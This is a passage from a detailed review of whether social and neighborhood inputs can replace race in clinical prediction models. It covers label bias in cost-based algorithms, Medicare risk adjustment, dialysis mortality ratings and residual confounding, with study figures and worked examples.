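
Social inputs improved the ranking of patients about four times as much as race did, and adding race to the social inputs made no significant difference. This is the best evidence in the four studies that social inputs can replace race.

At the same clinical values, Black patients had about twice the odds of a hospital stay, and adding social inputs removed roughly two-thirds of that association. Howell and colleagues stress that race was then no longer statistically significant, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.99 to 1.65, so a sizable difference may remain. By a rough calculation, a model without race would underestimate Black patients' risk by about 7 percentage points with clinical inputs alone, and by about 2 points with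 social inputs added.

Part of the gain may come from the close correlation between the tract data and race. More than half of the Black patients lived in an area short of health professionals, compared with 8% of the white patients, and 87% of the patients in those areas were Black. However, higher social vulnerability and type of insurance also predicted hospital stays to a similar degree among white patients alone, so the social inputs must contain some information beyond race.

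The clinical inputs were also limited, with no diagnoses of lung or kidney disease. Public insurance may partly identify people who qualify because of a disability. As with the simple readmission scores, social data could therefore improve predictions more than they could in a model with a full medical record.

With social inputs included, the C statistic was 0.781 in a model for Black patients and 0.821 in one for white patients. Howell and colleagues don't give the matching figures without social inputs, so the racial gap may have narrowed or widened. They report that the false negative rate for Black patients fell when they added social data, but they don't give the size of the fall or the change in false alarms.

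Social inputs can replace race only where race was a proxy for social conditions. In the colorectal cancer study by Zink and colleagues, race partly compensated for poor family history records. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% for white participants but not at all for Black participants, who more often did not know their relatives' history. The results held when the researchers added education, household income and insurance.

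### When race raises Black patients' estimates

Doctors use the estimated risk of recurrence to decide how often to test patients after colorectal cancer surgery. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) followed 4,230 patients of Kaiser Permanente in Southern California. The inputs were age, sex and medical facts about the tumor and its treatment. Because none of the inputs were socioeconomic, the study can show what a model loses without race but not whether income or neighborhood data would make up for that loss.

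The model without race as an input had excellent calibration overall, but its calibration was worst for Black patients, with a slope of 1.51. It overestimated risk for low-risk Black patients and underestimated it for high-risk ones. Adding race and letting its effect vary with cancer stage brought the slope to 1.09. Fitting a separate model for each group, or letting race interact with every input, made predictions worse, probably because the groups were small.

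Khor and colleagues also compared errors at a 5% threshold. Net benefit in this table is a percentage of what a perfect model would achieve. In each pair, the figure for the model without race comes first.

| Group | False negative rate | False positive rate | Net benefit | Net benefit of flagging everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% → 7.9% | 69.1% → 64.1% | 62.7 → 60.4 | 50.5 |
| Black | 8.3% → 7.0% | 65.0% → 74.9% | 72.5 → 70.9 | 70.5 |
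| Hispanic | 12.0% → 9.2% | 70.0% → 75.7% | 65.2 → 66.2 | 67.5 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% → 1.6% | 64.4% → 81.9% | 65.7 → 67.5 | 62.3 |

Without race as an input, the model missed a larger share of recurrences in every minority group than among white patients. Khor and colleagues conclude that simply omitting race could worsen care for minority patients.

The table gives that conclusion little support for Black patients. About 76 of them had a recurrence, so the fall in the false negative rate from 8.3% to 7.0% amounts to one person, while false positives rose by about 47 people. At a 5% threshold, one caught recurrence is worth 19 unnecessary flags, so net benefit fell. Hispanic and Asian patients gained from the race term, but Hispanic patients would have done even better if doctors had ignored the model and tested everyone closely.

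In the earlier diabetes screening example, leaving race out similarly made Asian patients' risk estimates too low but changed few decisions. According to *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023), that error persisted after adding family history and other factors. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024), which used 477,558 patients' records, found that a diabetes model without ethnicity underestimated risk for Asian and Black patients. Adding ethnicity raised Asian patients' net benefit by 32, and the improved model scored 9,435 on the same scale.

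### When race lowers them

Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, used 376,211 emergency visits to Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, the hospital that also supplied the intensive care data used by Yang and colleagues. They trained a neural network to predict admission from what staff know when a patient arrives: age, sex, vital signs, urgency score, time and means of arrival, and the patient's main complaint in words. The network had no social inputs. They trained it 50 times with race and 50 times without, from matched starting points, so that random differences in training would not be mistaken for an effect of race.

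Race barely changed the C statistic for all patients, which went from 0.838 to 0.839. It lowered the average predicted chance of admission by 3.1% for Black patients and 5.0% for Hispanic patients and raised it by 1.9% for white patients. (The paper's abstract gives other figures, which come from a version with equal numbers in each group.) The errors moved much more than the averages:

| Group | False negative rate, without race → with race | False positive rate, without race → with race |
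|---|---|---|
| White | 35% → 35% | 17% → 18% |
| Black | 46% → 57% | 11% → 7% |
| Hispanic | 51% → 61% | 10% → 6% |
| Asian | 42% → 46% | 10% → 9% |

Licoppe and colleagues warn that a model with race could lead to missed or delayed admissions for Black and Hispanic patients. That is possible, but the false negative rate alone overstates the harm. Among the 25,073 test visits by Black patients, adding race to the model removed about 735 correct flags and 774 false ones. About 49% of the visits that lost a flag therefore ended in admission, as one would expect for patients right at a 50% threshold, the usual default. For Hispanic patients, the figure was about 43%. Judged by the hospital's records, these were borderline cases, and accuracy rose slightly for both groups.

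The threshold therefore matters as much as the race term. A 50% threshold implies that a missed admission is as bad as a false alarm. An emergency department that considered a miss four times as bad would use a 20% threshold, and race would then change the flags for a different, much less sick group of patients.

The infection calculator for young children that Anderson and colleagues studied also had a race term that lowered Black children's estimated risk. The race-free version replaced race with medical facts and used no social inputs. With this version, 27 of 112 Black children gained a recommendation for a catheter and 7 lost one. Among 180 other children, 8 gained one and 35 lost one.

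### Whether the recorded outcome is the right one

Doctors decide whom to admit, so a model trained on admissions learns to predict those decisions. If doctors admit Black patients less readily than equally sick white patients, adding race as an input helps the model reproduce that disparity. This is a form of label bias, and measuring accuracy against the same records cannot detect it.

*Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* compared Black and white emergency patients at a Boston hospital and the University of Michigan, matched on age, sex, complaint and urgency score. White patients were more likely to be admitted. They were also more likely to get a blood count, a metabolic panel and a blood culture, tests that can reveal a reason to admit a patient.

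National figures from 2005 to 2016 show a similar pattern. In *Trends of Racial/Ethnic Differences in Emergency Department Care Outcomes Among Adults*, Black adults had 6% lower odds of admission than white adults after adjustment for demographics. The difference was 7% after adding socioeconomic factors and 10% after also adding clinical facts and urgency scores. Social inputs would probably not replace race in this task, because they don't account for the difference. For Hispanic adults the gap disappeared after full adjustment, although race lowered their estimates most in Boston.

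Neither comparison proves that Black patients got too little care. White patients may have had some admissions they did not need, or may have been sicker in ways an urgency score doesn't capture. Leaving race out would not resolve this uncertainty, since the race-free network was trained on the same decisions and still missed 46% of Black patients' admissions and 35% of white patients'.

Cancer recurrence is closer to a biological fact than a hospital admission is, so a race term that tracks it is easier to defend. But Khor and colleagues identified recurrences from diagnosis codes and patterns of care, so they may have missed some in patients who got fewer follow-up scans. The COVID-19 outcome was also an admission. If doctors in Alabama were slower to admit Black patients, the real difference in severe illness was larger than the recorded one, and a model that matched the records perfectly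 would still underestimate Black patients' needs.

How much a race term can be trusted also depends on what the prediction is used for. *Predictably unequal* separates decisions where one answer is plainly better for the patient, such as whether to offer a donor organ, from decisions where either answer can be wrong, such as whether to take a statin. Using race is much harder to justify in the first kind. Follow-up testing after cancer surgery is more like the statin decision. Emergency admission is too when beds are free, but when beds are short it becomes more like the organ decision.

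Were and colleagues advise using race only when it makes a model fairer and the developers clearly understand what it represents in their data. The Boston researchers could understand this better by predicting an outcome other than admission, such as death or a return to the emergency department within a few days among patients sent home. If Black patients fared worse than white patients with the same predicted risk, their lower admission rate would look like unmet need.

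## Medicare costs and mortality ratings: outcomes shaped by unequal care

Many prediction tools in American health care predict how much insurers will spend on a patient. Spending is a less direct measure of illness than hospital admission, which requires a doctor to judge someone ill enough for a bed. It is a convenient measure because every bill is recorded, and sicker people do cost more on average. But spending also depends on whether people can get an appointment, pay their share of the bill and find a doctor who orders the right test. Two equally sick people with unequal access to care run up different bills, and a model trained on those bills rates one as sicker than the other.

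This is label bias, which also made length of stay a doubtful outcome in heart failure. Random errors in a recorded outcome mostly cancel out over many patients, but label bias arises when the errors for some group tend to be in the same direction.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

In the best-known case, a 2019 study in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial tool that picked patients for "high-risk care management" programs, which give extra attention to a limited number of people with complex needs. The tool predicted future cost, and according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, it did so equally well for Black and white patients, so by the usual tests it had no racial gap. But Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients because they had less access to care. The tool therefore underestimated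 how ill they were, and programs were less likely to enroll them.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* repeats this estimate, which comes from a single algorithm at one academic medical center. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the researchers acknowledged this limit and later developed a corrected version of the algorithm that was fairer and more accurate.

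Other researchers then built checks for the same mistake. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* has users assess whether the predicted outcome is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Its developers tried it on hospital readmission models. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a method that compares how readily a model learns an outcome for each group. Its developers labeled a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients by total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions, and this small sample was enough to identify the least biased of the three labels.

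### More hospital stays at the same cost

Hammond and colleagues asked whether cost is equally misleading in Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. In *Social Determinants of Health Improve Predictive Accuracy of Clinical Risk Models* (2020), they linked 2016 and 2017 survey answers from 3,614 beneficiaries to their Medicare claims. About 11% were Black or Hispanic, and the researchers analyzed them as one group of roughly 400.

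After adjustment for other factors, Black and Hispanic beneficiaries were hospitalized for cardiovascular problems at 1.78 times the rate of white beneficiaries. Their annual costs were about the same ($336 lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance), so either their hospital stays cost less on average or Medicare spent less on the rest of their care.

Hammond and colleagues then compared four models, using age and sex alone, those plus existing illnesses, those plus social determinants, and social determinants alone. They judged each by its observed-to-expected ratio, the number of events that happened divided by the number the model predicted. The table shows the second model's results for Black and Hispanic beneficiaries. This model has no social inputs. The last column converts each ratio into the number of events predicted for every 100 that happened.

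| Outcome | Observed-to-expected ratio | Predicted for every 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Any hospital stay | 1.20 | 83 |
| Cardiovascular hospital stay | 1.70 | 59 |
| Death | 0.79 | 127 |

Adding social determinants brought the ratio close to 1 for every outcome. For white beneficiaries, the ratio was similar in all four models. Social inputs therefore corrected a racial gap in calibration, as their supporters hope, but most of the larger studies did not find this effect.

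The ratio is easy to do well on, though, because a model could score a perfect 1 by giving every Black and Hispanic beneficiary the group's average risk. That also weakens the finding that social determinants alone did as well as a clinical model, or better. The group had only 400 people, and if about 4% of them died, the ratio of 0.79 compares 16 deaths with about 20 expected. A model fitted to so few people needs to be tested on new beneficiaries.

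Even if the correction holds up, its effect on patients depends on which outcome the model predicts. A model with social inputs that predicts cardiovascular hospital stays will raise the scores of Black and Hispanic patients, who have more of those stays than expected from their diagnoses, while a model that predicts cost will reproduce what Medicare spent on them. Hammond and colleagues conclude that cost may be a poor stand-in for clinical risk in vulnerable groups.

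### How a social input can widen the gap

Social inputs can make matters worse when the outcome is cost. Suppose 400 patients compete for 200 places in a care program, and half of them are poor. In each half, 100 people are moderately ill and need $8,000 of care a year, and 100 are severely ill and need $12,000. Better-off patients get all the care they need, but poor patients get less. These figures are in thousands of dollars:

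| 100 patients of each kind | Care needed | Amount spent | Predicted cost, illness only | Predicted cost, illness and poverty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better-off, moderately ill | 8 | 8 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Better-off, severely ill | 12 | 12 | 9.5 | 12 |
| Poor, moderately ill | 8 | 5 | 6.5 | 5 |
| Poor, severely ill | 12 | 7 | 9.5 | 7 |

The first model's only input is how ill each patient is. Moderately ill patients cost either $8,000 or $5,000, so it predicts the average, $6,500, for all of them. For severely ill patients, it predicts their average, $9,500. Every prediction is wrong, but the severely ill still rank above the moderately ill, so the 200 places go to the 200 severely ill patients.

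The second model also uses whether a patient is poor as an input, and it predicts every bill exactly. A severely ill poor patient now has a predicted bill of $7,000, below the $8,000 for a moderately ill better-off patient, so all 200 places go to better-off patients.

If 60% of the poor patients and 20% of the better-off patients are Black and the rest are white, the severely ill include 80 Black and 120 white people. The first model misses none of them. The second misses 60 of the 80 Black patients (75%) and 40 of the 120 white patients (33%), although neither model uses race. Anyone who tested the two models against the billing records would choose the second.

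Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, worked out when this happens. Their result concerns a model trained on a proxy, such as cost, when the outcome that matters is something else, such as need. When a developer adds an input, the average squared error about need changes as follows:

change in error = spread added to the predictions − 2 × (covariance of the new predictions with need)

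Both terms compare patients with the same values for the model's earlier inputs. The covariance is positive if the new predictions tend to be higher for patients with greater need. The new input helps only if twice the covariance exceeds the added spread. It does harm if the new predictions are unrelated to need or tend to be lower for patients with greater need.

In the example, poor and better-off patients with the same illness need the same care, so the covariance is zero. Adding poverty to the model cuts the average squared error for cost from 4.25 to 0 and raises it for need from 4.25 to 8.5 (in squared thousands of dollars). But if a proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise, extra inputs generally help, as most modelers assume.

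The real situation may be worse than the example because people who seldom see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on record. A poor patient with two recorded conditions is therefore probably sicker than a better-off patient with two. Poverty would then go with both greater need and lower cost, so a model that predicts cost would move poor patients' scores in the wrong direction. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues make a similar argument about arrests. If two people have the same arrest record, the one from a heavily policed neighborhood has probably committed fewer offenses, but a model that predicts future arrests will give that person the higher risk score.

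They also tested the idea on a synthetic version of the original patient records that Obermeyer's team had released. Both of their models predicted future cost. One used 150 inputs, including past spending, age, sex and race, while the other dropped those and kept 128 measures of current health. At every program size, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year.

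Zanger-Tishler and colleagues didn't directly test income or neighborhood as inputs. They removed past spending and demographics together, so it is unclear which of them caused the harm. Three recorded chronic diseases are also an imperfect measure of need, since undiagnosed diseases aren't counted. But past spending depends partly on access to care, so including it in a cost model may already introduce much of the same distortion as a poverty score would.

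### Social factors in Medicare payments

The same question affects large sums of money in Medicare, which increasingly pays health plans and groups of doctors a set yearly amount per person instead of paying for each service. A formula called risk adjustment raises the amount for people whose demographics and diagnoses predict higher costs.

*Risk Adjustment And Promoting Health Equity In Population-Based Payment* (McWilliams, Weinreb et al., 2023) compared the risk-adjustment formula's predictions with actual spending in samples of Medicare beneficiaries from 2012 to 2017. Among people of the same age, sex and county with the same diagnoses, Medicare spent $574 less a year on Black beneficiaries and $1,462 less on Hispanic beneficiaries than on white beneficiaries (summarized in McNulty, 2023, *Adding Social Factors to Risk Adjustment Not Enough to Reach Health Equity*).

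The formula leaves out race, so it overpredicts spending on Black and Hispanic beneficiaries. Payments based on its predictions would give plans and doctors $376 more per Black beneficiary and $1,264 more per Hispanic beneficiary than Medicare was spending, and $198 less per white beneficiary. Black and Hispanic beneficiaries reported worse general and mental health and more difficulty with daily activities, so lower need probably doesn't explain the lower spending.

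A modeler would normally treat the $376 as a calibration error, but correcting it by adding race or social inputs would take that money away. McWilliams and colleagues argue that risk adjustment should serve the goals of the payment system, including equity, and that payments for disadvantaged groups should exceed what Medicare now spends on them. They warn that adding social factors to predict spending "may be counterproductive or accomplish little". Their argument depends on plans spending the extra money on the patients it is meant for, which higher payments encourage but do not guarantee.

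A study of one Medicare Advantage plan, a private plan that Medicare pays this way, covered 61,469 members in 2019. Each one-point increase in the Area Deprivation Index (ADI), ranked nationally from 1 to 100, was associated with $11.08 less in yearly spending per member, after adjustment for demographics and clinical characteristics. A payment formula that included the index would therefore pay about $550 less for a member at the 90th percentile of deprivation than for an otherwise identical member at the 40th. The index had a correlation of just 0.16 with members' own reports of social needs and explained only 0.02% of the variation in spending, so the plan would lose that money for almost no gain in accuracy.

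*Area-Level Socioeconomic Disadvantage and Health Care Spending*, a systematic review, found that more deprived areas generally had higher spending, both for older people with chronic diseases and after surgery. One explanation is that people in poor areas cost more because they are sicker, but cost less than equally sick people elsewhere. In some settings, though, poverty may raise costs even at equal illness, for example when a lack of routine care leads to expensive emergencies. In those settings, a social input would raise poor patients' scores. Developers can check whether it raises or lowers scores by looking at the sign of the social term in their own data.

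### Incomplete records

Unequal care also leaves gaps in the inputs. One study that Razzano reviewed tested a model that predicted asthma attacks in children at a single clinic. The study measured each family's social position by the value and size of its home, and compared the poorest quarter with everyone else. The model's balanced error rate, the average of its false negative and false positive rates, was 1.35 times as high for the poorest children as for the others. Asthma severity was missing from the records of 41% of the poorest children, compared with 24% of the others.

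Razzano's summary attributes the errors to gaps in the records. That is plausible, but severity was not among the model's five inputs, so the missing severity entries can only indicate that the records were less complete in general. The sample was also tiny, with only 15 of the poorest children in the test group, eight of whom had an attack. If the model had identified one more of those eight, the ratio would have fallen from 1.35 to about 1.2.

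A second model in the same study did use the housing measure, along with race and a wider range of clinical inputs. Its balanced error rate was still 1.25 times as high for the poorest children. It missed half of their attacks and about a quarter of the other children's, compared with 62% and 41% for the first model. Both groups improved, but the relative gap in missed attacks grew. For the poorest children the improvement is one child, and the two models were of different types, so this is weak evidence for or against using social inputs.

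*Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models* used the same housing measure to check models that predict dementia. Error rates were higher for poorer patients in both patient groups, except with one type of model in one group. The study points to another possible cause: better-off patients far outnumbered poorer ones in the training data, an imbalance that more complete records would not fix.

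Heavy use of health care can distort a model too. The bias checklist cites a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury all predicted stroke. These aren't relevant to stroke, but they identify people who see doctors often. Such a model may underestimate the risk for people who rarely do.

A social input might help here by letting a model treat a blank field in a poor child's record differently from one in a rich child's. But the model could learn this difference only if the outcome were recorded equally well for both. If poor families more often manage an attack at home, more of their children's attacks will go unrecorded, and the model will learn that a blank field in a poor child's record means low risk.

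### Dialysis ratings without race

Medicare also uses predictions to rate dialysis centers, which filter the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. It publishes a mortality rating for each center based on the standardized mortality ratio, which *The profile inter‐unit reliability* defines as the center's observed deaths divided by its expected deaths. A statistical model fitted to patients across the country uses the characteristics of the center's patients to estimate its expected deaths. A ratio above 1 means more patients died than expected.

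The model's inputs included race and ethnicity. In July 2025, Medicare officials stopped collecting both on several federal forms, including the one staff complete when a patient starts treatment for kidney failure. Effective December 31, 2025, they also removed the fields where centers attested to screening patients for social needs, according to CMS's *Removal of Facility Commitment to Health Equity* (2025). Medicare is therefore unlikely to have individual-level social data to replace race, though it could still match patients to census data by address.

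Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) describes a simulation that the university's researchers published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2026. They used data on 6,895 dialysis centers from 2017 to 2020 to calculate each center's mortality rating with and without race and ethnicity.

| Centers | Change when race and ethnicity were left out |
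|---|---|
| Highest proportions of Black patients | 27% moved to a better category |
| Most socially disadvantaged patients | Nearly 22% moved to a better category |
| Fewer disadvantaged patients | About 15% moved to a worse category |

According to the university's announcement, the change could affect the ratings of thousands of centers. "Thousands" may be a little high, since 27% of all 6,895 centers is about 1,860.

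The direction of these changes implies that the current formula predicts fewer deaths among Black patients than among others with the same recorded characteristics. Suppose 24 patients die at a center where most patients are Black. If the formula with race predicts 20 deaths, the ratio of actual to predicted deaths is 1.20. Without race, the formula might predict 23 deaths, and the ratio would fall to 1.04, which is nearly average.

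In the simulation, leaving out race almost eliminated the gap in ratings between centers with many disadvantaged patients and those with few. This does not mean the two groups of centers gave equally good care. If Black patients on dialysis are healthier than others in ways the records miss, the old formula correctly predicted fewer deaths among them, and the new one would hide poor care at the centers that treat them. The old formula may also have been unfair to those centers by counting against them deaths caused by their patients' poverty. In that case, dropping race would offset that error by introducing another.

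Better social inputs in the formula could only partly separate these explanations. They would raise the expected number of deaths at centers with many poor patients, which is fair if hardship outside the center caused the deaths. But if poor patients die more often because they get worse dialysis, the same adjustment would hide the bad care, much as a cost model with a poverty input builds low spending on the poor into its predictions.

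Patients choosing a center, and doctors referring them, could mistake a change in the formula for a change in care. Kalli Koukounas Green, the study's lead author, worries that patients will act on a better rating without knowing why it improved. Centers also use the ratings to decide where to invest in quality, so those with many Black patients could lose a useful warning about their quality. Some centers with few disadvantaged patients could lose referrals even though their care is no worse than before.

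Medicare has not made clear how it will calculate future ratings. The change may take effect gradually, because patients who began treatment before July 2025 probably still have their race on file, while newer patients do not.

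## Why better prediction does not explain racial differences

The dialysis formula predicts fewer deaths among Black patients, but it does not show why. A prediction model learns which patients tend to have an outcome, and an input can help with that without causing the outcome. Finding that neighborhood data improved the predictions for Black patients therefore does not by itself show that neighborhoods explain why Black patients do worse. That conclusion depends on three separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

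| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Social inputs improve prediction | The same model with and without them, tested on patients it has not seen |
| Social factors statistically account for a racial difference | The difference before and after adjustment for well-measured social factors |
| Social factors cause the difference | Evidence that changing those factors would shrink it |

Whether a social factor improves a model's predictions is a separate question from whether it explains a racial difference. Suppose living alone doubles the risk of dying after a hospital stay and is equally common among Black and white patients. Adding it to a model improves the predictions but accounts for none of the racial difference. Now suppose poverty is the whole reason Black patients die more often, and that it kills by damaging the kidneys. A model that already includes a kidney blood test may gain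 nothing from adding poverty.

The reclassification gain of 0.22 from adding ZIP code data for Black heart failure patients is evidence only about prediction, not about what causes racial differences. Likewise, the failure of county data to improve predictions in intensive care doesn't mean that poverty is harmless.

### A survey in which the mortality gap disappeared

The strongest evidence that social factors statistically account for a racial difference comes from a national survey. In *Social determinants of health and premature death among adults in the USA*, Bundy, Mills and colleagues (2023) used the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, which is designed to represent Americans living outside institutions. They used death records through 2019 to follow 48,170 people aged 20 to 74 who took part between 1999 and 2018, and found 3,194 deaths before the age of 75. The yearly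 rate of these deaths, standardized for age and sex, was 852 per 100,000 for Black adults and 546 for white adults.

The researchers turned each person's survey answers into eight yes-or-no social factors. Each ratio in the table is the death rate of people with a factor divided by the death rate of people without it, at the same age and with the other factors held constant.

| Factor | Black adults | White adults | Death rate ratio | Share of the racial gap |
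|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family income under three times the poverty line | 67% | 41% | 1.45 | 24% |
| Government health insurance or none | 50% | 28% | 1.45 | 19% |
| Not married or living with a partner | 56% | 32% | 1.37 | 18% |
| Unemployed | 26% | 18% | 2.15 | 16% |
| Did not finish high school | 23% | 10% | 1.43 | 11% |
| Food insecurity | 35% | 15% | 1.21 | 9% |
| Does not own home | 53% | 25% | 1.04 | 2% |
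| No regular place of care | 24% | 17% | 1.00 | 0% |

Before adjustment for these factors, Black adults died prematurely at 1.59 times the rate of white adults. After adjustment, the ratio was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.10).

Unemployed people died at 2.15 times the rate of others, and 26% of Black adults were unemployed, compared with 18% of white adults. By a rough calculation, that difference alone would make the Black death rate about 8% higher than the white rate. Repeating the calculation for every factor in the table and multiplying the results gives a Black death rate about 50% higher, which is most of the observed gap.

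Bundy and colleagues write that social factors "completely explain" the Black-white difference, but also that an observational study can't definitively establish causality. The press coverage left out that caveat. According to Healio's *Social determinants of health contribute to racial disparities in premature deaths* (2023), Bundy said in a press release that the causes of the difference had been explained for the first time.

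Some of the factors in the table are unlikely to be causes. Insurance accounts for nearly a fifth of the gap, but the researchers doubt that having government insurance directly raises the risk of death. People often qualify for it because they are poor, old or disabled, so the variable probably reflects some of those differences. The survey also counted about 20% of adults as unemployed, several times the usual official rate, so that group probably includes many people who were too ill to work, as in the Baltimore heart study. Adjusting for unemployment therefore removes some of the difference in how sick people already were, whatever made them sick.

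The gap's complete disappearance is also a little suspicious. Eight yes-or-no variables describe a person's life only crudely. For example, a family just above the poverty line and a family at nearly three times that line both count as low-income, and the Black families in that group are probably poorer on average than the white ones. Crude measures usually leave part of a gap in place, as explained below. The lack of any remaining gap here suggests that some of the variables, such as unemployment, also reflect illness. If so, two errors in opposite directions may have roughly canceled out.

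The results for Hispanic adults are even harder to reconcile with a complete social explanation. Hispanic adults fared worse than white adults on most of the eight factors but died prematurely at 0.84 times the white rate. After adjustment, the ratio fell to 0.50. Something the survey did not measure is associated with this halved death rate, and Bundy and colleagues suggest protective social behaviors and cultural values. If unmeasured factors matter that much for Hispanic adults, they could matter for Black adults too.

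Earlier work with the same survey explained only part of the Black-white gap. Beydoun, Beydoun and colleagues (2016), in *Racial disparities in adult all-cause and cause-specific mortality among US adults*, followed 16,573 people from an earlier round, 4,207 of whom died. The death rate was still higher for Black adults after adjustment for age, sex and income relative to the poverty line. Bundy and colleagues report that income explained 40% of the gap in that analysis and 62% in another, compared with 24% in their own. The analyses cover different years and include different sets of other factors. When factors tend to occur together, the share of the gap attributed to each depends on which others are in the model.

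### Long hospital stays and prostate cancer

After adjusting for severity of illness and hospital characteristics, the heart failure registry study of ZIP codes and length of stay attributed 25.8% of the risk of a long stay to social factors for Black patients and 10.1% for other patients. These percentages apply within each group and do not measure how much of the gap between the groups is due to social factors. If 30% of Black patients and 25% of other patients had long stays, removing the attributable part would leave about 22% in both groups, so social factors would account for the whole gap. If the figures were 30% and 20%, the same percentages would leave 22% and 18%, and close to half of the gap would remain.

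These shares also depend on the assumption that a ZIP code's conditions cause long stays. If people in poorer areas stay longer because the nursing homes nearby are full, raising their incomes would not shorten their stays.

The result is more dramatic for prostate cancer. *Evaluation of Social Determinants of Health and Prostate Cancer Outcomes* (Vince, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) combined 47 American studies covering 1,019,908 men, scored each study on how fully it accounted for social determinants, and compared the death rates of Black and white men at each score level.

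| How fully studies accounted for social determinants | Studies of deaths from prostate cancer | Death rate ratio, Black to white |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 5 | 1.29 |
| Moderately | 15 | 1.09 |
| Most fully | 5 | 0.86 |

Black men had a higher death rate from prostate cancer than white men with little adjustment, but a lower rate with the fullest adjustment. The pattern for deaths from any cause was similar but weaker, with ratios of 1.17, 1.02 and 0.94 as adjustment increased.

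The score measures more than social conditions, though. It also gives points for adjusting for age, other illnesses and how far the cancer had spread, because a fair comparison of survival requires these adjustments. Of the 47 studies, 42 adjusted for age and 41 for the extent of disease, but only 15 for income and six for insurance. Adjusting for the extent of disease can hide a social effect. If Black men are diagnosed later because they have less access to screening, comparing men whose cancers have spread equally far leaves out the deaths that the delay caused.

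The comparison is also between different studies, not between lighter and fuller adjustment in the same men. Studies earned points for standardized treatment and equal insurance benefits, which are typical of clinical trials and the veterans' health system. Men who join trials are often healthier than other patients, and this selection may work differently for Black and white men. If social disadvantage fully explained the gap, the ratio should settle near 1 as adjustment improves, but it went past 1. Vince and colleagues state that the association they found is not causal, and Yang and colleagues warn against reading the reversal as a sign that racial disparities don't exist.

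Comparing countries avoids some of these problems. According to *Association of Race and Ethnicity With Prostate Cancer–Specific Mortality in Canada*, Black men there did not have a higher rate of death from the disease. A large inborn difference between Black and white men should appear in both countries. But the comparison doesn't identify which American conditions are to blame, because Black Canadians differ from Black Americans in more than their health system. Many more of them are immigrants or the children of immigrants.

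### How crude adjustment creates an effect of race

When a racial gap remains after researchers adjust for social factors, the remainder may only be residual confounding from crude measures of social conditions. Kaufman, Cooper and McGee (1997) explain in *Socioeconomic Status and Health in Blacks and Whites* that calling the remainder biological is usually a mistake for this reason.

Here is an invented example. Everyone has a 2% risk of death, plus 2 points if they are poor. Race has no effect. In one ZIP code, 60% of Black patients and 40% of white patients are poor, so the true average risks are:

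- Black patients: 2% + 0.6 × 2 points = 3.2%
- White patients: 2% + 0.4 × 2 points = 2.8%

An analyst who has only patients' ZIP codes gives everyone in an area the same predicted risk, which is 3.0% if the area has equal numbers of Black and white patients. The model underestimates Black patients' risk by 0.2 percentage points and overestimates white patients' risk by the same amount. The remaining gap of 0.4 points looks like an effect of race. Adding race to the model would improve its calibration, which gives a developer good reason to include it but is not evidence that race itself affects the body.

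Kaufman and colleagues identify four ways this can happen. One is using group averages, as with the ZIP code. Another is dividing a continuous quantity into broad categories, as the national survey analysis did with income.

Measurement error is a third problem, and it affects individual-level data too. Suppose the analyst in the example has each patient's own poverty status, but the record is wrong for one in five patients of each race. Among patients recorded as poor, 86% of Black patients and 73% of white patients are actually poor. Among patients recorded as not poor, 27% of Black patients and 14% of white patients are actually poor. In both groups, a racial gap of about 0.26 points remains, nearly two-thirds of the original. Software that extracts social factors from clinical notes could easily be wrong that often.

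Fourth, the same measurement can mean different things for different groups. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* (Nuru-Jeter, Michaels and colleagues, 2018) reviews how researchers use race and social position, and its clearest example is wealth. Black families have a fraction of the savings and property of white families with the same income, so they have less to fall back on when someone gets sick. The same number of years in school is not equivalent either if one group's schools were worse. When a model compares a Black patient and a white patient with equal incomes, the Black patient therefore often has less wealth.

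The health benefit of income may also differ by race. According to *The Benefits of Higher Income in Protecting against Chronic Medical Conditions*, higher income goes with fewer chronic illnesses among both Black and white Americans, but the link is a little over half as strong for Black Americans (coefficient −0.04) as for white Americans (−0.07). In the national survey, however, the links between social factors and death were mostly similar across racial groups.

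A study in Ohio allows a direct comparison of area-level and individual-level adjustment. Zhu, Rhodes and colleagues (2025), in *Individual income and race-associated differences in prostate cancer mortality*, followed 82,852 men with prostate cancer. The data included the Area Deprivation Index for each man's census block group, which contains 600 to 3,000 people, and an estimate of his home's value from the property website Zillow. The table gives Black men's rate of death from causes other than prostate cancer, relative to white men's. Every row also adjusts for age, insurance and cancer severity.

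| Social measures in the adjustment | Ratio, Black to white | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Deprivation index, no home price | 1.26 | 1.20 to 1.32 |
| Home price, no deprivation index | 1.12 | 1.06 to 1.19 |
| Both | 1.02 | 0.95 to 1.09 |

With adjustment for only the deprivation index, Black men died of other causes 26% more often than comparable white men. Adjusting for home prices removed most of that difference. An analysis by ZIP code might have left more of it.

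Home prices are an imperfect individual measure. Zillow's estimates draw on sales of other homes in the area, so they are partly neighborhood data. A renter may also live in an expensive building. The researchers had to use 2022 prices for men diagnosed as early as 2004, and prices were missing for 46% of Black men and 30% of white men.

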